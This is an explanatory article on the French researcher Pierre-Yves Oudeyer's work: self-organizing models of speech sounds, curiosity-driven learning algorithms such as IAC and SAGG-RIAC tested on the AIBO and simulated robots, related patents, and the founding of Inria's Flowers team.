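# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer: from Sony Computer Science Laboratory to Inria's Flowers team

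## Education and doctoral work on the origins of speech, 1999–2003

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (born 17 December 1977) is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. From 1999 to 2007 he worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris (Sony CSL), a basic-research laboratory. He received his doctorate in 2003 with a thesis on the origins of speech. In 2004 he and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan founded a group at Sony CSL for developmental robotics, the study of robots that acquire skills step by step as infants do. He moved to Bordeaux in 2007. In 2008 he founded Flowers, a research team at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and he has headed it since. Oudeyer's *Short Bio* also lists a stay at Microsoft Research in Montreal from September 2021 to June 2022.

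### Training and the move to Sony

At secondary school, Oudeyer became fascinated by experiments in which researchers taught apes elements of human language. He described this interest in *La jeune garde de la science* (2015), a feature on young researchers in the French science magazine *La Recherche*. The experiments had shown him that studying other species could help explain human intelligence. He also named the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose talking computer he took as a pretext for asking questions about people. He concluded that robots could serve the same purpose as the apes, and that a researcher could build them to order.

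Oudeyer studied theoretical computer science at the École normale supérieure in Lyon, then took a DEA, a French master's-level degree, in artificial intelligence at the University of Paris VI. He then went to Sony CSL, whose director, Luc Steels, was described by La Recherche as a world pioneer of evolutionary linguistics. Researchers in this field let robots interact to model how languages first appeared among humans. Steels and the computer scientist Jean-Pierre Briot supervised Oudeyer's doctoral thesis.

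Steels strongly influenced Oudeyer's choice of subject. In the preface to *Self-Organization in the Evolution of Speech* (2006), Oudeyer recalls that he had already read Turing, von Neumann and Minsky and had come to think that computers could serve the cognitive sciences as particle accelerators serve physics, by re-creating simpler versions of the brain under controlled conditions. Meeting Steels turned him towards language, and he chose to study speech sounds as a compromise between complexity and generality. Steels told *La Recherche* that many students ask for a clear subject and close guidance, while Oudeyer very soon wanted to follow his own ideas. The thesis reflects this independence, as it departs from the way Steels's circle usually built its models.

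### Language games and their limits

Steels treated a language as a self-organizing system, one in which order across the whole system arises from local interactions, with no plan or central control. Oudeyer's favourite illustration is the termite nest, which he describes in *The Self-Organization Revolution in Science*, the opening chapter of the 2006 book. A nest can rise several metres and has an elaborate architecture, yet no termite has even a partial plan of it. Each termite follows very simple rules, such as picking up a lump of earth and dropping it where the chemical signal is strongest. Knowing everything about a termite's brain would therefore not be enough to understand the nest.

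To study language in this way, a researcher programs a population of agents, the software equivalents of robots, and gives them a simple routine for interacting in pairs, which Steels and his colleagues called a language game. The researcher runs the game repeatedly to see whether the population settles on common words or sounds, even though no agent can observe the whole population. Kaplan, who worked alongside Oudeyer at Sony CSL, had used this approach to study vocabulary in his Paris thesis, *L'émergence d'un lexique dans une population d'agents autonomes* (2000), which Steels co-directed.

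The leading model of the emergence of speech sounds was Bart de Boer's. *Investigating the Emergence of Speech Sounds* presents its results as a confirmation of Steels's theory. De Boer's agents play an imitation game in which one agent, the speaker, utters a vowel from its repertoire and the hearer replies with the closest vowel in its own. The speaker then signals "good" or "bad" depending on whether the reply matches the original vowel. Vowels that lead to successful rounds gain in score and the others die out, and after many rounds the agents share a vowel system. Oudeyer's first work at Sony CSL stayed close to this model. *The Epigenesis of Syllable Systems* describes agents that build a shared set of syllables from scratch, and his research page, *Self-Organization in the Evolution of Speech*, describes his syllable model as an extension of de Boer's.

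Oudeyer then criticized what people took the imitation game to explain. An agent that plays it must take turns, copy another agent's sound, recognize when another agent is copying it, and understand a signal that means "good". Those are conventions, and a population that has them already communicates. *The Self-Organization of Speech Sounds*, the 2005 article in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* that summarizes the thesis model, uses a French distinction: de Boer explains how *les langues*, particular languages, form, but leaves open how *le langage*, language as such, forms. The same holds for Kaplan's naming game, whose agents can pass each other labels from the start. If the first speech code needed a prior code, the explanation is circular. Oudeyer wanted a mechanism that required fewer social skills, an aim reflected in the title of an earlier paper, *The social formation of acoustic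 codes with "something simpler"*.

### How the model works

Human speech has a few properties that any such mechanism must produce. The mouth can take a continuous range of positions, but each language builds all its words by recombining a small, fixed set of them. Speakers of a language share this set, which differs from one community to another. Japanese speakers, for instance, do not hear the difference between the first sounds of "read" and "lead". Some sets are also far more common across the world than others.

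An agent in Oudeyer's model consists of a simulated vocal tract, a simulated ear and two maps of 500 artificial neurons each. Every neuron has a preferred vector, a point that represents a vocal tract position in the motor map and a sound in the perceptual map. The program initially scatters these points at random over the whole space, so a young agent's vocalizations are spread evenly over everything its vocal tract can do.

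A typical population has 20 agents. One interaction runs as follows.

1. The program picks two agents at random, one to vocalize and one to hear. The first activates two, three or four of its motor neurons in sequence, again at random, and its vocal tract moves smoothly from each preferred position to the next.
2. The vocal-tract model turns the movement into sound, and the ear model turns the sound into a string of points in the perceptual space.
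3. Each neuron in the hearer's perceptual map responds more strongly the closer the heard point *s* lies to its preferred vector *v*. The response *G* follows a bell curve whose width is a parameter, σ. The neuron then moves a little towards the sound: *v* becomes *v* + 0.001 · *G* · (*s* − *v*).
4. The activity passes along weighted connections into the motor map. The program finds the most active motor neuron there and shifts the preferred positions of the others towards it by the same rule.

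With σ at 0.05, the value in all the main simulations, *G* peaks at about 8, so the shifts are tiny, and one heard point moves a neuron less than one percent of the distance. Still, after hearing a sound, an agent is slightly more likely to produce something similar later, because the shifts leave more of its motor neurons near the position that makes it. Oudeyer compares this with phonological attunement in very young babies, whose babbling drifts towards the sounds around them.

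The fourth step works only if the connections between the maps are right, and the agents learn these connections by babbling. When an agent hears its own voice, both maps are active at once. Using a version of Hebb's rule from neuroscience, the program strengthens the link between two neurons when both are more active than usual and weakens it when one is more active than usual and the other less. Over time, the links encode which movement makes which sound.

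At the start, every agent produces and hears every sound equally often, so the pulls on the neurons cancel out. Phonemes emerge because this equilibrium is unstable. The agents choose their sounds at random, so some sounds will by chance occur a little more often than others. Neurons shift towards those sounds, which makes the agents produce them more, which shifts more neurons. After 2,000 interactions, when each agent has heard roughly a hundred vocalizations, the evenly scattered points have collapsed into a few tight clusters, and every vocalization runs between the same few positions. In the run that Oudeyer illustrates, all 20 agents have the same three clusters. A second run with identical settings produces different clusters, and often a different number of them.

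When Oudeyer ran the program with a single agent that heard only itself, clusters still formed. So the discreteness comes from the loop between perception and production inside one agent, and does not require interaction with others. Agents that hear each other settle on the same clusters, while isolated agents each settle on their own.

The other variation changes σ, the only parameter with a decisive influence. With σ at 0.05, the agents end with 3 to 10 clusters, and at 0.01 they end with 6 to 15. If σ is too small, the initial equilibrium becomes stable and the agents keep producing unstructured noise. If it is too large, everything merges into a single sound. Every run would eventually merge this way, because the neurons only attract each other, but the attraction fades so fast with distance that separate clusters would need billions of time steps to meet. Oudeyer therefore speaks of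 "crystallization" rather than convergence, and ends a run once the clusters stop changing.

### Whether the agents imitate each other

The agents in Oudeyer's 2005 article do not imitate each other, although La Recherche reported that an algorithm pushes his systems to make sounds and to imitate each other constantly. The article defines imitation as reproducing another's vocalization, immediately or later. An agent in the model never answers a sound or stores one to reproduce. It cannot tell its own voice from another's or detect that other agents exist. There is also no pressure to communicate, since agents gain nothing from being understood and no rule rewards sounds for being easy to tell apart. The companion paper, *The self-organisation of combinatoriality and phonotactics in vocalisation systems* (2005), lists the same features as absent and extends the model to simple rules about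 which sounds may follow which.

The magazine's wording is partly excusable, because Oudeyer himself describes the same neural equipment as the minimum for "adaptive vocal imitation" in a 2013 book chapter, *Self-Organization and Complex Dynamical Systems in the Evolution of Speech*. The term is close to what researchers of animal behaviour call vocal learning. Imitation in this looser sense includes a bird whose song comes to resemble the songs around it, without the bird copying any one song on any one occasion. This kind of imitation is built in, because step 4 makes each agent's output follow its input. That is a substantial assumption, and the agreement among agents follows from it fairly directly. The discreteness is more surprising, since the program has no rules about categories.

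### The comparison with real vowels

Oudeyer ran the model with two kinds of vocal tract. The first was deliberately unrealistic, a linear formula in which equal movements always produce equal changes in sound. In a real vocal tract, a small movement of the tongue hardly alters the sound in some positions and alters it a great deal in others. Kenneth Stevens's quantal theory, an established explanation of phonemes, attributes them to this unevenness. The clusters still formed in Oudeyer's linear runs, so phonemes can exist without the unevenness, though he concedes that it may well help.

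The linear model cannot predict *which* sounds a population will choose, because its clusters fall anywhere. Oudeyer therefore used de Boer's model of the human vocal tract, which computes the main frequency peaks of a vowel from lip rounding, tongue height and tongue position. A model of the ear then reduces these peaks to two dimensions. With these two models added, some regions of the space attract more neurons than others from the first few hundred interactions onwards, and the final clusters tend to lie there.

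He ran this version 500 times with the same settings and compared the resulting vowel systems with those of 451 languages in UPSID, a database of languages' sound inventories. In both sets, the most common number of vowels is five. In de Boer's model, the most common number was four, and de Boer had to change the noise level to get larger systems. For systems with fewer than eight vowels, the most common arrangement in the simulations is generally also the most common in real languages. The most common system overall is /a, e, i, o, u/, which makes up 25 percent of the simulated systems and 28 percent of the real ones, according to the 2013 chapter.

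The model produced one four-vowel system in 9.1 percent of the runs and one five-vowel system in 6 percent, but neither occurs in any language in the database. It also fails to produce the large vowel inventories that a minority of languages have. Oudeyer suggests that these may require a pressure to communicate efficiently, which would give models like de Boer's a role at a later stage in the history of speech. The comparison covers only vowels because he had no efficient model of how the vocal tract makes consonants.

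### A possible origin and the actual one

A good match with the world's vowels does not show that speech began this way. Critics object that the simulations rest on strong assumptions that are unrealistic or very hard to check. Some add that the simulations model too many things at once, each of them crudely. Oudeyer answers the second objection by saying that some phenomena appear only when the parts interact, and that most of the parts have no agreed detailed model.

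He largely accepts the first objection and claims less. His reasoning is abductive, meaning that it starts from a known result and looks for premises that could lead to it. A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient for a shared sound code, or that some supposed ingredient is unnecessary, but not what actually happened. The findings about unnecessary ingredients seem more secure. If a simulated population reaches a shared code with no feedback or turn-taking, such codes are possible without them, whereas showing that one mechanism is sufficient doesn't rule out any other.

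In the opening chapter of the 2006 book he goes further and asks readers to judge the work by whether it is useful, not whether it is true. He describes the relation between his agents and human beings as one of analogy. This is candid, but it makes the theory hard to refute, and usefulness to other theorists is a weak substitute for a test. The 2013 chapter states more plainly that checking these hypotheses against biological observation "remains to be done".

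The more ambitious part of the reply concerns natural selection. An evolutionary account of speech usually starts from function. Björn Lindblom, for example, had shown that common vowel systems are close to the best possible for keeping vowels distinct. Oudeyer accepts this but thinks it leaves out how evolution could have *found* such a system among the enormous number of possible ones. His model for a fuller answer is D'Arcy Thompson's account of the honeycomb. Hexagonal cells need the least wax, so selection would favour bees that build them. Yet a genome that spells out the construction of exact hexagons is a needle in a haystack. Thompson noticed that wax cells, warmed by the bees and packed together, behave much like packed droplets, which take on hexagonal shapes by themselves. Selection only had to find bees that pack roughly regular cells, and physics did the rest. (Modern bees may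 have the hexagon wired in as well, Oudeyer allows; the argument is about how the shape first arose.)

In the 2013 chapter he summarized the idea as "self-organization proposes, and natural selection disposes" and applied it to speech. Agents with narrowly tuned neurons (a small σ) learn to match sounds to movements well but form no phonemes. Many animals learn their calls by ear, which may help them mark group membership. If human ancestors could do the same, a modest widening of the tuning would have been enough to produce a shared code of recombinable sounds, and selection could have kept the change because such a code was useful.

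The widening could also have spread by chance, without offering any advantage, because it has no drawbacks, including for vocal learning. Oudeyer finds this second possibility particularly stimulating. The code would then have existed without a function before it was used for speech, an example of what biologists call exaptation. Songs of zebra finches and humpback whales fit this idea, since these animals reuse basic units in them without having language, and nobody is sure what the units are for. The simulation is compatible with both histories, so it cannot show which one occurred.

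Oudeyer was also bothered that his agents had no internal reason to make sounds. They vocalized because the program sent them a signal at random times. According to La Recherche, the question of what drives such systems to vocalize led him to child development, and from there to curiosity. He connected curiosity with speech in *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms* (2016), where he argues that motivation and active exploration play a part in forming speech.

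### The two books

Oudeyer submitted his thesis, *L'auto-organisation de la parole*, at Paris VI in 2003. A biographical note from the Collège de France lists two prizes for his research on the origins of language, from *Le Monde* in 2004 and from ASTI in 2005. The Evolutionary Linguistics Association gave him an award in 2016. Oxford University Press published the English book, *Self-Organization in the Evolution of Speech*, in 2006 as the sixth volume in a series on the evolution of language. James Hurford, a linguist at Edinburgh and one of the series editors, translated it from the French. In the preface, Oudeyer warns readers not to expect a definitive answer and calls the book a tool for thinking about the origin of speech.

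Oudeyer's French book on the subject, *Aux sources de la parole* (Odile Jacob, Paris), did not appear until 2013. Its cover text begins, as the Oxford book does, with mountains, dunes and ice crystals, and raises the question of whether speech might get its structure from the same kind of process that forms them.

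## Curiosity-driven robots at Sony, 2004–2007

The agents in Oudeyer's speech model vocalized only because the program prompted them at random moments. Infants babble, kick and handle objects for months without prompting and mostly without reward, and Oudeyer wanted to know what makes a learner practise at all. According to La Recherche, psychologists had recognized this kind of motivation since the 1950s but had no adequate tools for modelling it. In 2004 Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan founded the developmental robotics group at Sony CSL to model it in robots.

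Kaplan, an engineer by training, had worked at the laboratory since 1997. The first joint paper on the subject listed in Oudeyer's *Publications* dates from 2003 and describes a system that moved its head and learned to predict the position of bright points. Verena Hafner, who had just finished a doctorate in Zurich, worked in the group in 2004 and 2005. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the fullest account of what the group built.

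### Intrinsic motivation and learning progress

Intrinsic motivation is the drive to do or explore something for its own sake, not for an outside reward. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one intrinsically motivated because the work is interesting and the other extrinsically motivated by wanting a good grade.

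The psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that hunger, sex and the need for physical safety could not explain why animals, and especially people, explore. Daniel Berlyne added that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow similarly holds that people enjoy challenges slightly beyond their current skill. An engineer cannot program a robot from these ideas alone, because they do not define intermediate novelty as a number the robot can compute from its own experience.

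Oudeyer and Kaplan used learning progress, the rate at which a learner's errors fall, as their measure. A learner makes no progress on activities it has already mastered or cannot learn. One that seeks progress therefore prefers activities of intermediate difficulty, and nobody has to define "intermediate" in advance.

Oudeyer and colleagues also had a practical motive. Roboticists who wanted a machine to learn in stages usually built the easier versions of a task by hand and wrote a separate reward function for each task. Oudeyer and colleagues accepted that this works for one or two tasks, but a robot that learns throughout its life would need it done for thousands. People are also poor judges of what will be easy for a robot.

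### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

The group called its algorithm Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). It repeats the following cycle.

1. The program predicts what the robot's sensors will read after an action. In the version used for the experiments, it looks up the most similar past case and predicts the same result.
2. The robot acts. The program compares the prediction with the actual reading and records the squared difference as the error.
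3. The program files each experience in a region, a set of similar combinations of sensor readings and actions. At first there is only one region. When a region becomes too full, the program cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Both halves inherit the region's record of errors.
4. For each region, the program calculates how fast the error has been falling.
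5. The program draws up a list of possible next actions, finds the region each belongs to, and selects the action whose region shows the fastest fall. Some of the time it picks an action at random instead, which gives neglected regions another chance. (The 2007 article puts this share at 35 percent in the description of the method and at 15 percent in the first set of results.)

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2005), in *The Playground Experiment*, set out the fourth step as a difference between two averages. Let *Ē*(*t*) be the average of the most recent errors in a region, up to its *t*-th prediction. Learning progress is then

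LP(*t*) = *Ē*(*t* − τ) − *Ē*(*t*),

the average error a little while ago minus the average error now. In the 2007 experiments, τ was typically 15 predictions, with a smoothing parameter of 25 for the averages. The count *t* advances only when the robot does something in that region, so the comparison still works if the robot leaves an activity and returns to it much later.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a robot has three regions.

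| Activity | Earlier average error | Current average error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall (already mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching a television with no signal (pure noise) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Biting a toy (being learned) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

IAC selects the toy. Once the prediction error for the toy settles at, say, 0.05, progress drops to zero and the robot turns to something else. A robot that simply sought the highest error would keep watching the television, because its random "snow" never becomes predictable. The television example comes from Oudeyer and colleagues, who add a more dangerous one in the 2007 article, a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

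The division into regions matters as much as the subtraction. If a robot compared its latest error with the one just before, regardless of what it had been doing, its error would fall from 0.90 to 0.02 when it turned from the television to the wall. This apparent gain of 0.88 is far more than the robot could get from the toy, and it could collect this false reward forever by looking back and forth. IAC compares errors on the wall only with earlier errors on the wall, so it finds no gain.

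Statisticians already had methods for choosing the most informative next example, but these typically assume that noise behaves in the same regular way everywhere. IAC doesn't need this assumption because it measures progress from the robot's own errors. However, estimating progress this way takes many trials, and the estimate keeps going out of date. In *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, Oudeyer calls estimating progress efficiently "highly challenging" and lists later algorithms that address the problem.

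### A test in simulation

The group first tried IAC on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a sensor for its distance from a toy. The robot had to predict that distance. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in a second band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in a third band made the toy stop, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds and was learnable, but harder to predict than in the second band. The program had no information about these bands.

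For about the first 250 steps, the robot produced all sounds equally often. After that, it rarely made the sounds that led to random movement. It concentrated first on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on those that made the toy stop.

Oudeyer and colleagues compared how well IAC, a program that chose actions at random, and one that sought the highest expected error learned the harder, learnable band. Random choice was ahead at first because IAC started with the easy band. IAC overtook it after about 3,000 actions, and over 100 repetitions it learned the harder band about 2.6 times faster on average than random choice did. For the error-seeking program, they show a typical learning curve but give no averages, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against random choice.

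### The Playground Experiment

For the main experiment the group put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could bite one of the toys and set another swinging by hitting it. The robot could not walk. Andrew Whyte had designed three basic movements for it, controlled by five continuous settings:

- turning the head, with one setting for each of two directions;
- "bashing" with a leg, with a strength and an angle;
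- crouching to bite, with a depth.

The robot's three sensors each returned 0 or 1 to show whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. Black-and-white tags on the toys made them easy to detect. The program started without any link between these readings and the robot's movements. It had to learn, for example, that biting produces a result only when the robot faces a toy it can bite. Bashing was even harder because the sensor for swinging objects was on the head, so the robot had to look at the toy while hitting it, which random actions almost never achieved.

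In the run that the 2007 article describes in detail, the behaviours appeared in this order:

1. random use of all the movements;
2. looking around, with no biting or bashing;
3. biting in all directions;
4. bashing, again without facing any toy in particular;
5. looking at and around one of the objects;
6. biting the right toy, often successfully;
7. bashing the right toy, often successfully.

Nobody had programmed the last two as tasks. During some periods late in the typical run described in the 2005 paper, the robot directed the right movement at the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by choosing at random.

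Oudeyer and colleagues reported running the experiment "several times" on the physical robot. Each run took many hours, so to get statistics they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, trained a program to reproduce them, and ran IAC 200 times in this simulated playground. This shortcut was reasonable because the toys came to rest after every action, so each result depended only on the action just taken.

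The robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in all 200 simulated runs and a period of frequent successful bashing in 78 percent. In 34 percent, it followed a full sequence that began with looking, with untargeted biting before targeted biting and untargeted bashing before targeted bashing. In a large majority of runs, the robot focused on biting before bashing. Some runs went quite differently. In one, the robot was bashing the right toy before it had focused on anything else. The group compares this mix of regularity and variation to that seen in infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

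The 34 percent figure is hard to interpret because Oudeyer and his colleagues report no matching runs with a random or error-seeking robot, though they consider it high given how many sequences were possible. The order also partly reflects the designers' choice of movements, which created a gradient from easy to hard that IAC then found without help. Looking has two settings, biting three and bashing four, as the group points out, and the robot tended to take them up in that order.

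The group also deliberately simplified the program. It chose each action only for the progress expected from that action, so it could not take a dull step now to reach a better opportunity later. It also had no goals, which Oudeyer's later algorithms at Inria added.

### From the play mat back to infants

Oudeyer and colleagues introduced the term "progress niche" for the kind of situation that holds the robot's attention, one in which the learner is currently improving fastest. A niche depends on the environment, the learner's body and what the learner already knows, and it disappears as the learner masters it.

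They used the idea to reinterpret the first months of life. Infants of one to two months repeat movements of their own bodies, which are the easiest things to learn to predict. From about two months they attend more to people, and parents make their responses predictable by taking turns with them. After five months their attention shifts to objects. Each shift could occur because infants had exhausted the previous niche. The group offered this as speculation and stated that the system was not a model of human development. The fit is weak evidence for the account, because it is easy to fit such an account to a sequence that psychologists already know.

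In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) returned to language. They placed a robot driven by learning progress among objects, only some of which communicated. They hypothesized that children discover communication while exploring and playing. If so, a model of language learning would not need to give its agents a special urge to communicate, just as the speech model had not needed rules for imitation.

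### Who introduced artificial curiosity

In *La Recherche*, Luc Steels credits Oudeyer with introducing the idea of curiosity-based learning. The Paris roboticist Olivier Sigaud says that Oudeyer and Kaplan's main contribution was creating "artificial curiosity", and that they were the first to show how a will to learn as fast as possible could guide children's exploration. Both know the work well, but neither is a neutral judge, since Steels supervised Oudeyer's thesis and Oudeyer's publication list includes papers written with Sigaud from 2013 onwards.

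Taken literally, Steels's statement is wrong. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published algorithms for curious machines by 1991, and Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first such agents to 1990. Much like Oudeyer, he describes a program that measures a learner's progress and turns it into a reward. The web page *artificial curiosity* calls this principle the "basis of much of the recent work in Developmental Robotics since 2004", the year of the first IAC paper.

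In their 2005 paper, Oudeyer and his colleagues grouped Schmidhuber's 1991 system with those that compare each error with the one just before it, regardless of the activity. They presented comparing errors from similar situations as their own addition. By 2007, they wrote that Schmidhuber had measured progress in similar situations, and that his system had learned faster even when parts of its world were pure noise. By their own account, then, neither rewarding learning progress nor using it to avoid noise was new.

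The group's advance was to make the idea work outside a grid. Schmidhuber's agent moved around a two-dimensional virtual world with four possible actions, and it treated two situations as similar only if they were identical. A physical robot never meets exactly the same situation twice. Schmidhuber had suggested that a neural network could generalize across similar situations, but the group doubted that this would work while the errors were changing so quickly. IAC builds its own categories as it goes. It also averages over many trials, whereas Schmidhuber compared the error just before a single experience with the error just after it, a difference that chance can easily distort. The group also claimed to know of no earlier system that had moved through more than one new stage of behaviour without a person intervening.

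In a 2017 evaluation report for Inria, the Flowers team makes a broader claim, calling IAC in the Playground Experiment the first intrinsic motivation system shown to scale to real robots and to continuous states and actions. Whether this is accurate depends largely on what "scale" means, since according to the 2007 article a few researchers had already tested artificial curiosity on real robots. The AIBO's actions were continuous, but its sensors returned only 0 or 1. The continuous sensor was in the simulated experiment. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that IAC led a physical robot through several stages of behaviour, using categories that the program had formed itself.

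*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, gives a compatible history. It traces a move from rewarding error to rewarding the reduction of error, and lists work on how skills develop among the later ways of formalizing that idea. Sigaud's point about children is a separate matter. The robots made it plausible that learning progress guides infants, but only experiments with people could test it.

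### Products and patents

Sony also used some of Oudeyer's work commercially, beginning with speech that conveys emotion. His patents on this date from 2001 and 2002. In one method, a program divides a voice into small pieces and alters their pitch, length or loudness to express a given emotion, for example by making the pitch rise across a piece or shifting the whole piece up. A companion patent covers recognizing emotion in a voice by filtering out the higher frequencies, typically above about 250 hertz, and computing statistics on what remains. Oudeyer presented the synthesis work in *The Synthesis of Cartoon Emotional Speech* (2002) at a conference on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. According to Oudeyer's *Patents*, the technology went into PlayStation video games and Sony's humanoid robot Qrio.

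With Kaplan he also adapted clicker training, which animal trainers use with dogs and dolphins, for robots. The trainer guides the robot towards a complicated behaviour through easier steps, signalling each success with a secondary reward such as a click, and gives the main reward when the robot completes the whole behaviour. The robot's motivation is extrinsic, unlike the intrinsic motivation the two men would soon study. Sony included clicker training in the software of the commercial AIBO.

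Two more patents with Kaplan cover curiosity. The first, dated June 2003, describes a device that rewards itself in proportion to how fast quantities such as predictability change. The second, dated July 2004, adds the central feature of IAC, which is to compare current knowledge with earlier occasions when the situation and action were similar. The United States granted them in 2009 and 2010, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Pierre-Yves Oudeyer*.

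It is less clear which products used the curiosity algorithms. Oudeyer's current home page lists both AIBO and Qrio, as does his biography in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, a 2021 interview article by Eppe and Oudeyer. On his patents page, however, he writes that "a part of this technology" went into Qrio, and he lists clicker training as the technology for the commercial AIBO. All these statements come from Oudeyer, and none explains what the curiosity algorithms did in either robot.

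## Founding the Flowers team and the European grant, 2008–2017

In 2007 Oudeyer left Paris and settled in Bordeaux with his family. He told La Recherche that Sony CSL had been perfect for exploring new lines of research, but that Inria was better suited to expanding an activity. According to his VideoLectures biography, he was at Inria from January 2008. *FLOWERS Interactions, exploration et apprentissage en robotique développementale et sociale*, the team's entry in the French national register of research structures (RNSR), lists him as the team's head from 1 April 2008, when he was 30. AuréHAL, a French directory of research units, gives the team's full name as *Flowing Epigenetic Robots and Systems*. Epigenetic robotics is another term for developmental robotics.

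Flowers is a project-team, the basic unit of research at Inria. Inria describes such a team as about twenty people under one leader, with a research project defined in advance, which the institute assesses every four years.

Inria shared Flowers with ENSTA ParisTech, an engineering school where David Filliat was a professor. Filliat had worked on robot mapping and navigation before Flowers, where he led research on how robots can use their own actions to learn to see. In one system, a humanoid robot first learned to pick out separate things while a person interacted with it. It then sorted them into objects, people and parts of its own body, and handled the objects to improve its models of them. Intrinsic motivation guided its choices. Céline Craye, a doctoral student at ENSTA, worked on a version of curiosity for robots that have to travel to see things. It weighs learning progress against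 the effort each action takes, which the program on the play mat did not take into account.

### What EXPLORERS promised and delivered

The money for the team's growth came largely from Europe. Oudeyer's EXPLORERS project won a Starting Grant in the European Research Council's 2009 call and ran from 1 December 2009 to 31 May 2015. The council's *Poppy, the 3-D printed robot set to inspire innovation in classrooms* (2015) gives the amount as €1,572,215.

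According to the project's original objective in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, 50 years of work on artificial intelligence had not produced a machine that could adapt to its surroundings as flexibly as a six-month-old child. EXPLORERS would therefore re-create the principles by which infants develop, instead of simulating adult intelligence directly. Alan Turing had proposed this strategy in 1950, as *Les robots curieux*, an article on Oudeyer's website, notes. The robots would start with little knowledge of their own bodies, learn skills that no engineer had specified, and then use these skills to learn the meanings of new words. Oudeyer wanted to apply this work to home robots, especially as companions in an ageing society.

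CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists three learning mechanisms and Poppy, a humanoid robot with a 3D-printed body. With the first mechanism, curiosity-driven exploration, robots learned to walk in any direction, reach with an arm and cast a fishing rod. The second mimicked physical maturation by freezing some of a robot's joints and senses and releasing them as learning advanced, which made very large spaces of possible movements manageable. The third combined curiosity with imitation, so that a robot could set its own goals and also take a person's advice about which goals were worth pursuing.

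The work on exploration came closest to what was promised. The final summary lists language among the aims but not the results, and it does not compare a robot with a six-month-old. The team did work on words, however, and the 2017 evaluation for Inria lists the grant as a funder of the team's language research. In one model from that research, a learner observed gestures along with spoken descriptions of them, and found word-like units by looking for patterns that occurred in both. This model was a real step towards learning what words mean, but it was still far from a companion in an unfamiliar home.

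### From choosing movements to choosing goals

IAC, the curiosity algorithm from Sony, chose movements for the play-mat robot dog, a robot with only five settings. Oudeyer and his doctoral student Adrien Baranes refined the algorithm at Inria and estimated that it was practical only up to about nine or ten control dimensions. It has to try enough movements in each region of the space of possible movements to estimate progress there, and that space grows much larger with every added joint.

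A robot arm with 15 joints can put its hand in one place using countless combinations of angles, and a robot that explores by choosing movements may spend its time trying them. It might learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions. To avoid this, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, introduced an algorithm that made the robot choose which results to aim for, called SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity).

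For example, a simulated arm with 15 joints moves its hand over a flat surface. A goal is a point on the surface, so two numbers define it. The program picks a goal, and the robot tries to reach it in small steps. For each step, the program looks up similar postures in its records and calculates which joint movements should bring the hand closer. If the hand's movement differs too much from the calculated one, the robot makes small random movements, typically 20, around its current posture, and the program records the results before going on. The attempt ends when the hand reaches the goal or the robot has made the maximum number of movements allowed.

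The program then scores the attempt by how much of the distance remains:

*C* = −(final distance from the goal) / (starting distance from the goal).

A perfect attempt scores 0. If the hand starts 20 centimetres away and stops 5 centimetres short, the score is −0.25. If it ends farther away than it began, the score is −1. The robot can also learn from a miss. In the basic version, the program records every point the hand passes through as a goal reached.

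As in IAC, the program divides the space into regions, but these are now regions of goals. It measures progress in competence over the latest attempts in a region, whose number is ζ:

interest = |sum of scores in the older half − sum of scores in the newer half| / ζ.

Suppose the last four scores in a region were −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 (these numbers are invented). The first two add up to −1.4 and the last two to −0.6, so the interest is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Scores stay low in a region far beyond the arm's reach and close to 0 in a mastered region. In both, interest falls to about zero once the scores stop changing. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, a region also becomes interesting when the robot gets worse there, for instance after a joint breaks, so the robot goes back to practise.

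The program chooses 70 percent of its goals by selecting a region, favoring those with higher interest, and picking a random goal inside it. It picks another 20 percent from anywhere in the space. For the remaining 10 percent, it selects an interesting region and sets a goal near the one on which the robot did worst. After each attempt by the robot, the program updates the scores and chooses another goal.

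### Why goals help a robot with many joints

Baranes and Oudeyer's clearest demonstration used a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint swung back and forth in a wave whose size and timing could be set, so every trial had 24 settings to choose. The result took only three numbers to describe, two for the robot's position on the ground and one for the direction it faced. Four programs ran 10,000 trials each. Two chose the settings, one at random and one by the older form of curiosity, and the other two chose goals, one at random and one by SAGG-RIAC.

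The two programs that chose settings never moved the robot more than 2.5 units sideways, the hardest direction for it to move because of its build. SAGG-RIAC reached 7.5 units and covered almost twice their range forwards and backwards. When Baranes and Oudeyer gave the robot 100 new positions to reach, SAGG-RIAC was the most accurate after about 1,000 trials. Choosing goals at random came second by the end, ahead of both programs that chose settings.

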